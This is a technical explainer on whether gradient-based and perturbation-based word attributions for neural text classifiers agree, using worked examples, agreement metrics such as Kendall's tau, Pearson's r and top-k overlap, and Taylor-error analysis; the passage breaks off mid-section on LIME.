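# Do gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of neural text classifiers agree?

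## What do the two kinds of explanation compute, and how is their agreement measured?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural text classifiers learn to do this well from labelled examples, but they have millions of learned weights, so we can't see directly why a particular text received its class. A common remedy is to give each word a number, called an attribution, that represents the word's contribution to that prediction.

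Gradient-based methods differentiate the classifier's output with respect to its input. Perturbation-based methods change the text, usually by removing words, and record how the output changes. Both produce numbers that are supposed to show which words mattered. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted.

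### From a review to a number

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses a short film review, "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", as a running example. The classifier in the example gives the review a 0.91 probability of being positive.

The classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are eight, since the possessive ending counts separately. It then turns each token into numbers. Simpler classifiers often use TF-IDF values: the number of times a word occurs in the text, multiplied by a weight that grows with the word's rarity in the whole collection, so that "unpredictable" gets a larger value than "the". Most neural classifiers use embeddings instead, learned vectors of a few hundred numbers per token. The network combines these vectors, layer by layer, into one score for each class,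 called a logit. A last function squeezes the logits into probabilities. With two classes, and with $z$ for the positive logit minus the negative one, that function is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and a probability of 0.91 corresponds to $z = 2.31$.

Below, $x$ is the whole input, $x_i$ is the vector (or single TF-IDF value) of word $i$, $n$ is the number of words, and $f(x)$ is the output being explained, which here is $z$.

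### Scores from the gradient

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the word's vector changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) traces its use as an explanation to work on image classifiers by Simonyan and colleagues. Text needs an extra step, because a word has hundreds of gradient entries and the reader wants one number. The plain gradient is usually reduced to its length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$, which measures how sensitive the output is to the word. The length has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a word that pushes the output towards "positive" from one that pushes it away.

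Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the word's own vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

Suppose the embedding of "best" had only two entries, (0.5, −1.0), and the gradient there were (2.0, 0.4). The score would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, a push towards "positive". This product is a first-order approximation of the effect of zeroing the word's vector. If the output kept changing at its present rate while the vector shrank to zero, it would fall by exactly $a_i$. In real networks the gradient changes along the way, so in general the score is only an estimate.

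Gradient-times-input can be a very poor estimate of how much the output changes when a feature is set to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but gradient-times-input is only 0.034 because the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$.

Integrated gradients deals with flat spots by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for "no information", to the actual input:

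$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Programs approximate the integral with an average over $K$ points. On the saturated curve, the method recovers the full 0.993. Its scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. The scores also depend on the baseline. Zero vectors and padding tokens are common choices for text, while *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of the mask token because that token appeared constantly during its model's training. Integrated gradients reduces to gradient-times-input when the baseline is zero and the average uses only one point, the input itself.

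### Scores from removing words

The leave-one-out score, also called occlusion or erasure, is the change in the output when one word goes and the rest stay:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If removing "best" lowered the logit of the comedy review from 2.31 to 1.50, that word would score 0.81. A program can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or setting its vector to zero. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) sets the vector to zero.

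Removing one word at a time can understate or overstate how much words matter. If "best" and "unpredictable" would each be enough to make the review positive, removing either changes the output little, so both score near zero. For the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, even though removing both features changes the output by only 1. Methods that remove many combinations of words are meant to correct for this.

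LIME is the best known. It draws many masks, vectors $m$ of zeros and ones that say which words stay, runs the classifier on each thinned-out copy $x_m$, and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{m} \pi(m)\Big(f(x_m) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

The weight $\pi(m)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models, usually those with many non-zero weights. The fitted $w_i$ are the attribution. They are a surrogate explanation because they describe a simple stand-in for the classifier. Published versions differ in detail, and Madsen and colleagues' version fits a logistic regression to the classifier's probabilities.

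Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with every word absent, put the words back in some order, and note how much the output jumps when word $i$ returns. The Shapley value is the average jump over all $n!$ orders:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \Big(f(\text{words before } i,\ \text{and } i) - f(\text{words before } i)\Big).$$

For the product above, the Shapley value of each feature is one half. Shapley-value sampling averages over $M$ random orders instead of all of them, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/M$. The leave-one-out score is one term of the Shapley average, the change in output when the word is added back last. As Sarpong and Commey explain, LIME's regression returns the Shapley values exactly under one particular choice of $\pi$ with no penalty, a variant called Kernel SHAP.

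### What the scores cost

A forward pass runs the network once from input to output. Gradient methods need little computation because a backward pass, which differentiates from output to input, computes the gradient for every word at once and takes computation of the same order as a forward pass.

| Method | Passes for a text of $n$ words |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient-times-input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
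| Integrated gradients | $K$ forward, $K$ backward ($K$ typically 20 to 300) |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ forward |
| LIME | $M$ forward, for $M$ masks, plus a regression |
| Shapley-value sampling | about $M \times n$ forward, for $M$ orders |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ forward |

The number of passes matters little for the eight-token review, where leave-one-out takes nine and exact Shapley values take 256. For a 500-word review, leave-one-out takes 501 passes, and computing exact Shapley values is infeasible.

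Atanasova and colleagues counted the operations each method needed for BERT, a widely used transformer network, on film reviews averaging 835 tokens. Gradient-times-input took 6.6 × 10⁵ operations, occlusion 8.05 × 10⁷ (roughly 120 times as many), LIME 4.98 × 10⁸ (750 times) and Shapley-value sampling 3.00 × 10⁹ (4,500 times). On tweets of about 20 tokens, occlusion took only 12 times as many operations as gradient-times-input. LIME's place in the order depends on how many perturbed copies of the text the user requests, and on pairs of short sentences it took fewer operations than occlusion.

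Running thousands of forward passes is practical for explaining one disputed decision, but often not for explaining every text in a test set for several models. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) left LIME out of its comparison for this reason. Removal scores are easier to interpret, though, because each is computed from the classifier's actual outputs on altered texts. If gradient-times-input reliably gave the same scores, or at least the same ranking, users could interpret its results in the same way after only one backward pass.

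### Correlations and the seven-word example

Agreement here means how similar two attributions are when they explain the same model's prediction on the same input. It differs from faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model used, because two attributions can match and both be wrong. Researchers mostly measure agreement with one of three correlation coefficients or with the overlap of the top-ranked words.

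Kendall's tau looks at every pair of words. A pair is concordant if both attributions put the same word of the pair higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d_i$ between a word's ranks in the two attributions. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

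Pearson's $r$ ignores ranks and works on the scores themselves, $a_i$ and $b_i$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

All three measures range from −1 to 1, and multiplying every score in one attribution by ten changes none of them. This suits users, since 24 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed held that the raw values of different methods are not comparable.

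The choice between ranks and scores can decide the result. Jukić and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-word review and two invented attributions of it:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Any reader would say that A and B agree, because both attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great". Seven words make 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant, but the other 15 are discordant because B reverses A's order among the unimportant words. Tau is therefore (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, and Spearman's coefficient is −0.25. Pearson's $r$, however, is 0.99.

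Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson's $r$ is the better measure. They care whether two methods give similar weight to the same words, and a rank correlation can obscure this by counting tiny differences among irrelevant words. The top ranks are also unstable when the highest scores are close together. On real classifiers, they found $r$ consistently higher than tau. For a recurrent network on long film reviews, the agreement between DeepLIFT (a relative of gradient-times-input) and integrated gradients was 0.28 by tau and 0.60 by $r$.

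However, a measure isn't better just because it gives higher values. The two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores with $r = 0.60$, tau would be about 0.41 even without a noisy tail, so the tail can explain only part of that gap.

Pearson's $r$ can also be misleading. The 0.99 for the same seven words depends entirely on "great"; without it, the other six scores correlate at exactly −1. When a text has a single dominant word, $r$ mostly reflects whether both methods found that word, and a high value is almost no evidence that they agree on the second or the tenth most important one. A user may want to know about those words if the obvious one was never in doubt.

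Noise among low-scoring tokens is still a practical problem. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effect of ablating tokens in two language models. It reports a lower correlation when all tokens are included, and suggests that noise among the many low-scoring tokens is the cause. Rank and linear correlation coefficients fail in different cases, so a study is easier to interpret if it reports both.

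### Overlap of the top words

Top-$k$ overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of words common to the two lists of $k$ highest-scoring words, so it leaves out all lower-scoring words. This focus on the top words matches how people read explanations, since the interviewed data scientists typically looked at the top five to ten features. A variant, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists together. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the top 20 tokens of medical abstracts.

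The overlap is hard to interpret because it depends on $k$. For the Rashomon review, it is 1 at $k = 1$, falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as $k$ goes from 2 to 4, then rises to 3/5, 5/6 and 1 at $k = 7$, where both lists contain every word. In a text of $n$ words, two random rankings share $k/n$ of their top $k$ words on average, so with a fixed $k$, short texts show more overlap by chance.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) tested a classifier of sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. For most pairs of methods, agreement rose with $k$, the number of top-scoring words compared. They propose choosing $k$ separately for each attribution by counting the words that score above both neighbours and above the text's average. This gave about 4.5 words for a Shapley-based method and 7.3 for integrated gradients. It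 also raised the measured agreement of integrated gradients and gradient-times-input with the other methods.

Their score, agreement@k, is the share of methods that list a word, averaged over all words that appear in at least one list. For two methods with lists of equal length, this equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so two lists with no word in common still score 0.5.

### Signs, probabilities and logits

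Some apparent disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The simplest case is comparing signed scores with absolute values. Another review in the survey by Madsen and colleagues reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". A hypothetical attribution for the class "negative" might give the five words −0.6, 0.3, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.2, where the negative score for "handsome" means that it counts against the class. Between these scores and their absolute values, tau is only 0.4 and Pearson's $r$ is 0.38, although the two lists differ only in their minus signs.

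This happens easily with embeddings, where the method of combining the entries determines whether the score keeps its sign. Atanasova and colleagues computed gradient-times-input both as the mean of the products, which is the dot product divided by a constant, and as their Euclidean norm, which is never negative. When compared with words that human annotators had highlighted, the norm version scored 0.624 and the mean version 0.356 for BERT on sentence pairs, while random scores reached 0.297. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out differences. The sign may also contribute, since human highlights have no sign and a signed ranking puts strongly negative scores at the bottom.

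Taking absolute values on both sides makes the comparison fair, but it hides cases where one method counts "handsome" for the class and the other counts it against. Of the 25 data scientists, 19 regarded such a mismatch as disagreement. Krishna and colleagues therefore add a measure called sign agreement, which counts a word in both methods' top lists only if both give it the same sign.

Measured agreement also depends on whether each method explains the logit or the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit $z$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is the same for every word in a text (0.082 at $p = 0.91$), so gradient-times-input gives the same ranking and correlations within that text for either output. Leave-one-out rankings can change with the output. Suppose removing one word raises the logit of the comedy review by 2 and removing another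 lowers it by 1. The first word has twice the effect on the logit, but the second has the larger effect on the probability, because removing the first moves it from 0.91 to 0.99 and removing the second moves it from 0.91 to 0.79. A study that compares gradients of the logit with changes in the probability will therefore find some disagreement caused by the sigmoid that converts one to the other.

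With three or more classes, even the gradient scores for a class's logit and its probability can diverge, because the probability depends on all the logits. A word that raises every logit equally gets a high score for the class's logit but zero for its probability.

It is easy to compare explanations of different outputs by mistake. In the formulas that Madsen and colleagues collect, the plain gradient and LIME explain a probability, while integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP explain a logit. Sarpong and Commey therefore begin investigating any disagreement by checking that both methods explain the same output over the same units, whether words or pieces of words.

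Texts that the classifier labels with high confidence make the mismatch worse when a study pools scores from many texts. The factor $p(1-p)$ drops from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so these texts contribute almost nothing to a pooled comparison of probability gradients. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces outputs to training data rather than to input words, shows that the gradient of $-\log p$ also vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. It avoids this by using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two classes is $z$.

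## When does gradient-times-input equal the effect of removing a word?

Gradient-times-input equals the leave-one-out score whenever the output changes at a constant rate as the word's vector shrinks to zero. Removing a word here means setting its vector to zero, because gradient-times-input approximates the effect of that change. Deleting the word from the text also shifts its neighbours and can give a different score.

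### The slope of a curve and its total rise

Multiply the vector of word $i$ by a number $m$, keep every other word as it is, and call the output $h(m)$:

$$h(m) = f(x_1,\dots,m\,x_i,\dots,x_n).$$

At $m=1$ the text is intact, and at $m=0$ the word is gone. The leave-one-out score is the total rise of this curve, $h(1)-h(0)$. The chain rule gives the slope at the intact text:

$$h'(1) = x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

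This is gradient-times-input. The interval has length one, so a constant slope would equal the total rise. That assumption gives the first-order Taylor approximation,

$$f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx f(x) - x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) already described the product of gradient and input as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

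The number $m$ is one entry of a mask whose entries can range from 0 to 1. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, multiplied an image by such a mask and obtained gradient-times-input by differentiating with respect to the mask where all its entries are 1. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, derived the version for text. Their classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, and uses it to look up the embedding. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Lowering the 1 to 0 shrinks the embedding to zero, just as lowering $m$ does.

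The plain gradient doesn't estimate the effect of removal, even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a forecast of capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for investments of \$100,000 and \$1,000. The second investment has the larger gradient, 10 against 1.05, but removing the first lowers the forecast by \$105,000 and removing the second lowers it by only \$10,000. These reductions equal the two gradient-times-input scores.

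### The second-order error

Taylor's theorem also gives the size of the error. If $f$ is smooth enough, then for some $\xi$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}) = x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \;-\; \tfrac12\, x_i^{\top} H_i(\xi)\, x_i.$$

$H_i(\xi)$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the entries of word $i$'s vector, evaluated with that vector scaled down to $\xi x_i$. Gradient-times-input is too small if the curve flattens as $m$ approaches 1, because the second derivative is then negative, and too large if the curve steepens.

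*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the vectors that a language model computes for each token inside its layers. The error is at most $\tfrac12\beta\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature between the vector $x_i$ and zero. This bound grows with the square of the vector's length, so the error can be largest for long vectors.

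The bound doesn't give the size of the error in practice because $\beta$ is unknown, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the error. They took eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, shrank one token's vector at one layer of the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the answer. In the quarter of cases where full removal mattered most, the median fall stayed within about 10% of the first-order prediction, though errors for single tokens could still be large. In a separate comparison, 72% of the tokens in the top 30% by first-order score were also in the top 30% by the effect of actually zeroing them, compared with 30% expected by chance.

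The error formula has no terms that pair word $i$ with another word. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove this for every order in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, showing that the leave-one-out score is gradient-times-input plus the higher-order terms in that one feature. (Their signs are reversed because they measure change from the input to the baseline.) The leave-one-out score still includes interactions between words. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands the same score around the baseline instead of the input and finds every interaction that involves the feature.

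The product $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) shows that gradient-times-input can equal leave-one-out even when the words interact. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it already depends on the other word. With $x_2$ fixed, the output is linear in $x_1$, so the second-order error is zero and both scores are 1. Expanded around zero, the function is a single interaction term, and leave-one-out assigns its full value to each word.

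Interactions add to the error when several vectors are set to zero together. Deng and colleagues show this for image patches, and the same algebra applies to a word that the classifier splits into two tokens. The effect of removing both tokens includes the interaction between them, which the sum of their gradient-times-input scores leaves out.

Many networks aren't smooth enough for the formula because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Such a network is made of linear pieces that meet at corners. Deng and colleagues therefore apply their theory to softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Within one linear piece, all second derivatives are zero, so gradient-times-input is exact if the path to $m=0$ stays inside that piece. If the path leaves the piece, the corners produce all of the error, and measuring the curvature at the input doesn't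 detect it.

Gradient-times-input can be much larger than the effect of removal when the function has a corner between the input and zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a single unit that computes $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, so setting $x$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. The slope is 1, so gradient-times-input is 10.1.

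For smooth models, one can also keep more terms of the Taylor series. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give each part of a prompt a deletion weight, 0 for kept and 1 for removed, and write the effect of removal as a full Taylor series in that weight, with the gradient giving the first term. They warn that using only the first term can underestimate the effect. On a prompt of twelve short passages, given to Llama-3.2-1B, the terms got smaller over the four orders they estimated. However, they had first directly measured the effect of removing the passage that contained the answer, so this result describes only the other eleven. They also removed passages by gradually masking the model's attention to them, not by shrinking their embeddings.

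### The average gradient along the path

Ancona and colleagues give an identity that needs no approximation. The total rise of a curve is the integral of its slope, so

$$f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}) = x_i\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f(x_1,\dots,\alpha x_i,\dots,x_n)\,d\alpha.$$

The leave-one-out score is the input times the gradient averaged along the path on which only that word's embedding shrinks to zero. Gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the start of the path, so the two scores agree closely when the gradient barely changes along it. If $x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f$ never moves more than $\delta$ from its value at the intact text, the scores differ by at most $\delta$. They can also agree by coincidence if this product varies along the path but its average equals its starting value.

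Gradient-times-input and leave-one-out give $x_1$ different scores when $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (2, 1), an example similar to one by Shrikumar and colleagues. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 doesn't change the output, because the minimum is still $x_2$. From 1 down to 0, the output falls at rate 1. The average slope is therefore one half, which multiplied by the input of 2 gives a leave-one-out score of 1. Gradient-times-input is 0 because the slope at $x_1=2$ is zero. For $x_2$, the slope is 1 all the way down to 0, so both scores are 1. A classifier that needs two words together could behave like this, and gradient-times-input would then give a nonzero score only to the weaker word.

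Integrated gradients has nearly the same formula, but it shrinks all the words at once. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the slope with respect to $x_1$ stays at 1 when only $x_1$ shrinks. When both inputs shrink to $\alpha$, the slope is $\alpha$, which averages one half as $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 0. So integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, while gradient-times-input and leave-one-out give each feature 1. There is no need to compute the integral for a single word, since two forward passes give the leave-one-out score directly.

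### Sensitivity-n and linear models

Scores for single words are more useful if they also predict what happens when several words go. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features removed. Writing $k$ for that number, since $n$ already stands for the length of the text, an attribution has the property if

$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

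for every set $S$ of $k$ features. Leave-one-out satisfies it for $k=1$ by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies it when $S$ contains all the features, which is completeness.

Their Proposition 4 covers five methods: gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out with a zero baseline, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass modified gradients back through the network. It states that all five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they all give the same scores.

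Gradient-times-input equals the effect of removing a word if the model is linear. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\cdot x_i$. The gradient for word $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient-times-input is $w_i\cdot x_i$, and averaging the gradient along any path gives the same result. Removing the word subtracts exactly this term from the output, and removing a set of words subtracts the sum of their terms. The two remaining methods modify the gradient only at non-linear units, so they also give $w_i\cdot x_i$ in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow film-review classifier that is nearly linear.

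The argument for the "only if" half is that a non-linear model must have two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. Each feature has only one score, so the scores can't match both the single removals ($k=1$) and the joint one ($k=2$).

That argument fails for models that are additive but not linear. In $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, each feature contributes nonlinearly, but the two features do not interact. The table compares this model with three others at (1, 1).

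| Model | Gradient-times-input, each feature | Leave-one-out, each feature | Integrated gradients, each feature | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n on the sum of squares, which isn't linear, so the "only if" is false for these two methods individually. One could still defend the proposition as a claim about all five methods together, because gradient-times-input gives 2 where removal gives 1 and so fails Sensitivity-n.

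The absolute-value model is a counterexample to that defence as well. At every input where the gradient exists, all five methods give feature $i$ the score $\lvert x_i\rvert$, and the scores of any set of features add up to the effect of removing that set. Yet the model is linear on a given task's inputs only if each feature keeps the same sign across them.

With the absolute values, as with the linear model, each feature's contribution changes at a constant rate as the feature goes from zero to its actual value. For word vectors, this condition is much weaker than linearity. For example, a classifier could pass each word's vector separately through a ReLU network without bias terms and add up the results. Doubling a word's vector would double its contribution, so all five methods would still coincide, even though the contribution could otherwise depend on the vector in a complicated way.

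Gradient-times-input and leave-one-out can agree with each other under even weaker conditions. For the product of two features, both methods give each feature the same score, but the two features' scores don't add up to the effect of removing both. A perfect match between the methods is therefore no evidence that words act independently or that their scores can be added.

### Saturation

The final sigmoid is a common source of curvature. Suppose a review has a logit of 4 and one word adds 3 of it, so that the logit is $1+3m$ as the word's vector shrinks. On the logit, the slope and the total rise are both 3. On the probability, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid,

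$$\text{gradient-times-input} = 3\,\sigma(4)\,(1-\sigma(4)) = 3\times 0.0177 = 0.053,$$

$$\text{leave-one-out} = \sigma(4)-\sigma(1) = 0.982-0.731 = 0.251.$$

The gradient estimate is almost five times too small. The curve is nearly flat at the intact text, with a slope of 0.053, but the slope is 0.590 once the word is fully removed. Adding higher-order terms of the Taylor series improves the estimate slowly, to 0.130 with two terms, 0.201 with three and 0.246 with four.

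The ranking of the words can still be right. Suppose four words contribute 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to the logit of 4.

| Contribution to the logit | Gradient-times-input on the probability | Leave-one-out on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| −0.5 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

Kendall's tau between the two columns is 1 and Pearson's $r$ is 0.95, although the top scores differ by a factor of almost five. The rankings match because the gradient scores are the logit contributions times a constant, and the probability rises with the logit, so removing a larger contribution always causes a larger drop. The same holds for any model that applies one increasing function to a sum of separate contributions, provided the scores keep their signs.

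Saturation deeper in the network can reverse the ranking of two words, because it may affect one and not the other. Take $f = (1-e^{-5x_1}) + 0.5\,x_2$ at (1, 1). The first term is nearly flat there, so gradient-times-input gives $x_1$ a score of only 0.034, although removing it lowers $f$ by 0.993. Both methods give $x_2$ a score of 0.5. Leave-one-out therefore ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient-times-input ranks $x_2$ first.

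Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit instead of the probability, for a related reason. With DeepLIFT, a single input that adds 50 to the logit scores 0.5 on the probability, but when two inputs each add 100, each scores 0.25. Explaining the logit removes the distortion caused by the final sigmoid, but not the distortion caused by any saturated units before it.

### Redundant words

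Under saturation, gradient-times-input and leave-one-out scores disagree if removing one word moves the input off the flat part of the curve. Otherwise they agree, but both can be misleading. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small ReLU network that computes $f = \min(1, x_1+x_2)$. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing either input leaves it at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. The gradient is zero wherever $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, so both gradient-times-input scores are zero too. Yet removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, because increasing either input raises the output along the first half of its path from zero.

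Reviews often contain this kind of repetition. Wallace and colleagues scored words by how much removing them lowered the share of similar training examples with the predicted label. In highly redundant reviews, such as one that expressed approval in four ways, sometimes no word received a significant score. Scores based on the classifier's own confidence missed fewer words, as expected if each repetition still raises the logit a little. These scores become exactly zero only when the output reaches a ceiling.

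Adding a minor third word to the ReLU example shows how this can affect measured agreement. Let $f = \min(1, x_1+x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$, with all three inputs at 1. Both methods give the words scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, so Pearson's $r$ between the two sets of scores is 1. Both rank the third word first, although removing it lowers $f$ by only a tenth as much as removing the other two together.

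## When does it match a surrogate fitted to many perturbed texts, as in LIME?

Gradient-times-input needs stricter conditions to match LIME than to match leave-one-out. LIME removes many words at a time instead of one, so its scores also depend on how those words interact.

As the previous section showed, gradient-times-input equals leave-one-out if the output is a sum of separate contributions, one per word, and each changes at a constant rate as the word's vector shrinks to zero. If LIME also removes words by setting their vectors to zero, it gives the same scores, apart from a small effect of the penalty term, because its linear model fits every output exactly.

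### LIME for text, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software treats a text with $d$ distinct words:

1. Draw a number of deletions $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
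2. Pick $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
3. Run the classifier on the thinned copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give the copy a weight that falls as $s$ rises.
5. Repeat this for 5,000 copies, then fit a linear model with one input per distinct word, 1 for kept and 0 for deleted.

The comedy review from the first section has eight distinct words. If the draw is $s=5$, the surviving words might be "best", "most" and "comedy". The weight of a copy is

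$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$ is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones. The kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. The three-word copy gets a weight of 0.30, and a copy that lacks only one word gets 0.97. The last step uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words the penalty hardly matters.

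Two documented defaults of the LIME package affect any comparison with gradients. The software returns scores for only ten words unless the user asks for more. It also treats all occurrences of a word as one feature, while a gradient method scores each occurrence separately. To make the scores comparable, a user can add up the gradient scores of repeated words, or switch LIME to a mode that treats each position as its own feature and replaces removed words with a placeholder.

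### How local is the fit?

LIME is equally likely to delete any number of distinct words, so the average copy loses slightly more than half of them. For a review with 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 5,000 copies lack exactly one word. The only altered copy that a word's leave-one-out score uses is the one missing just that word, which LIME generates about once in every two runs.

The weights move the fit back towards the intact text, but not very far. A copy missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has 0.14. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove in *GLIME* that, in the limit of many copies, weighting the copies has the same effect as drawing them in proportion to their weights and fitting an unweighted model. If copies were drawn this way, the average copy of a long text would lack about 30% of the text's distinct words, and 18% of the copies would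 lack more than half.

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME's explanations locally faithful because it gives more weight to perturbed copies near the original. They conceded that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the original. Tan and colleagues object that weighting can't make a sample local when the copies are far from the original. In their experiments on photographs, the distance between a copy and the original was typically about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector.

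The kernel width $\nu$ can decide the sign of a LIME score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at $\nu \approx 0.1$ and for it above 0.2. A gradient score doesn't depend on $\nu$, so its sign can match at most one of these LIME results.

Random sampling adds further disagreement. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys LIME's many variants and lists instability between repeated runs among its known problems. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee requires a number of copies that grows with $d^9$, far more than is practical. Still, on a review with 35 distinct words, the scores from 100 runs with default settings clustered around the predicted values. The calculations below use these limiting values, so any disagreement in them comes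 from the methods themselves.

### Two words, either of which suffices

Suppose again that "best" and "unpredictable" would each be enough to make the comedy review positive. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 when the words are present, the classifier computes

$$f = z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2.$$

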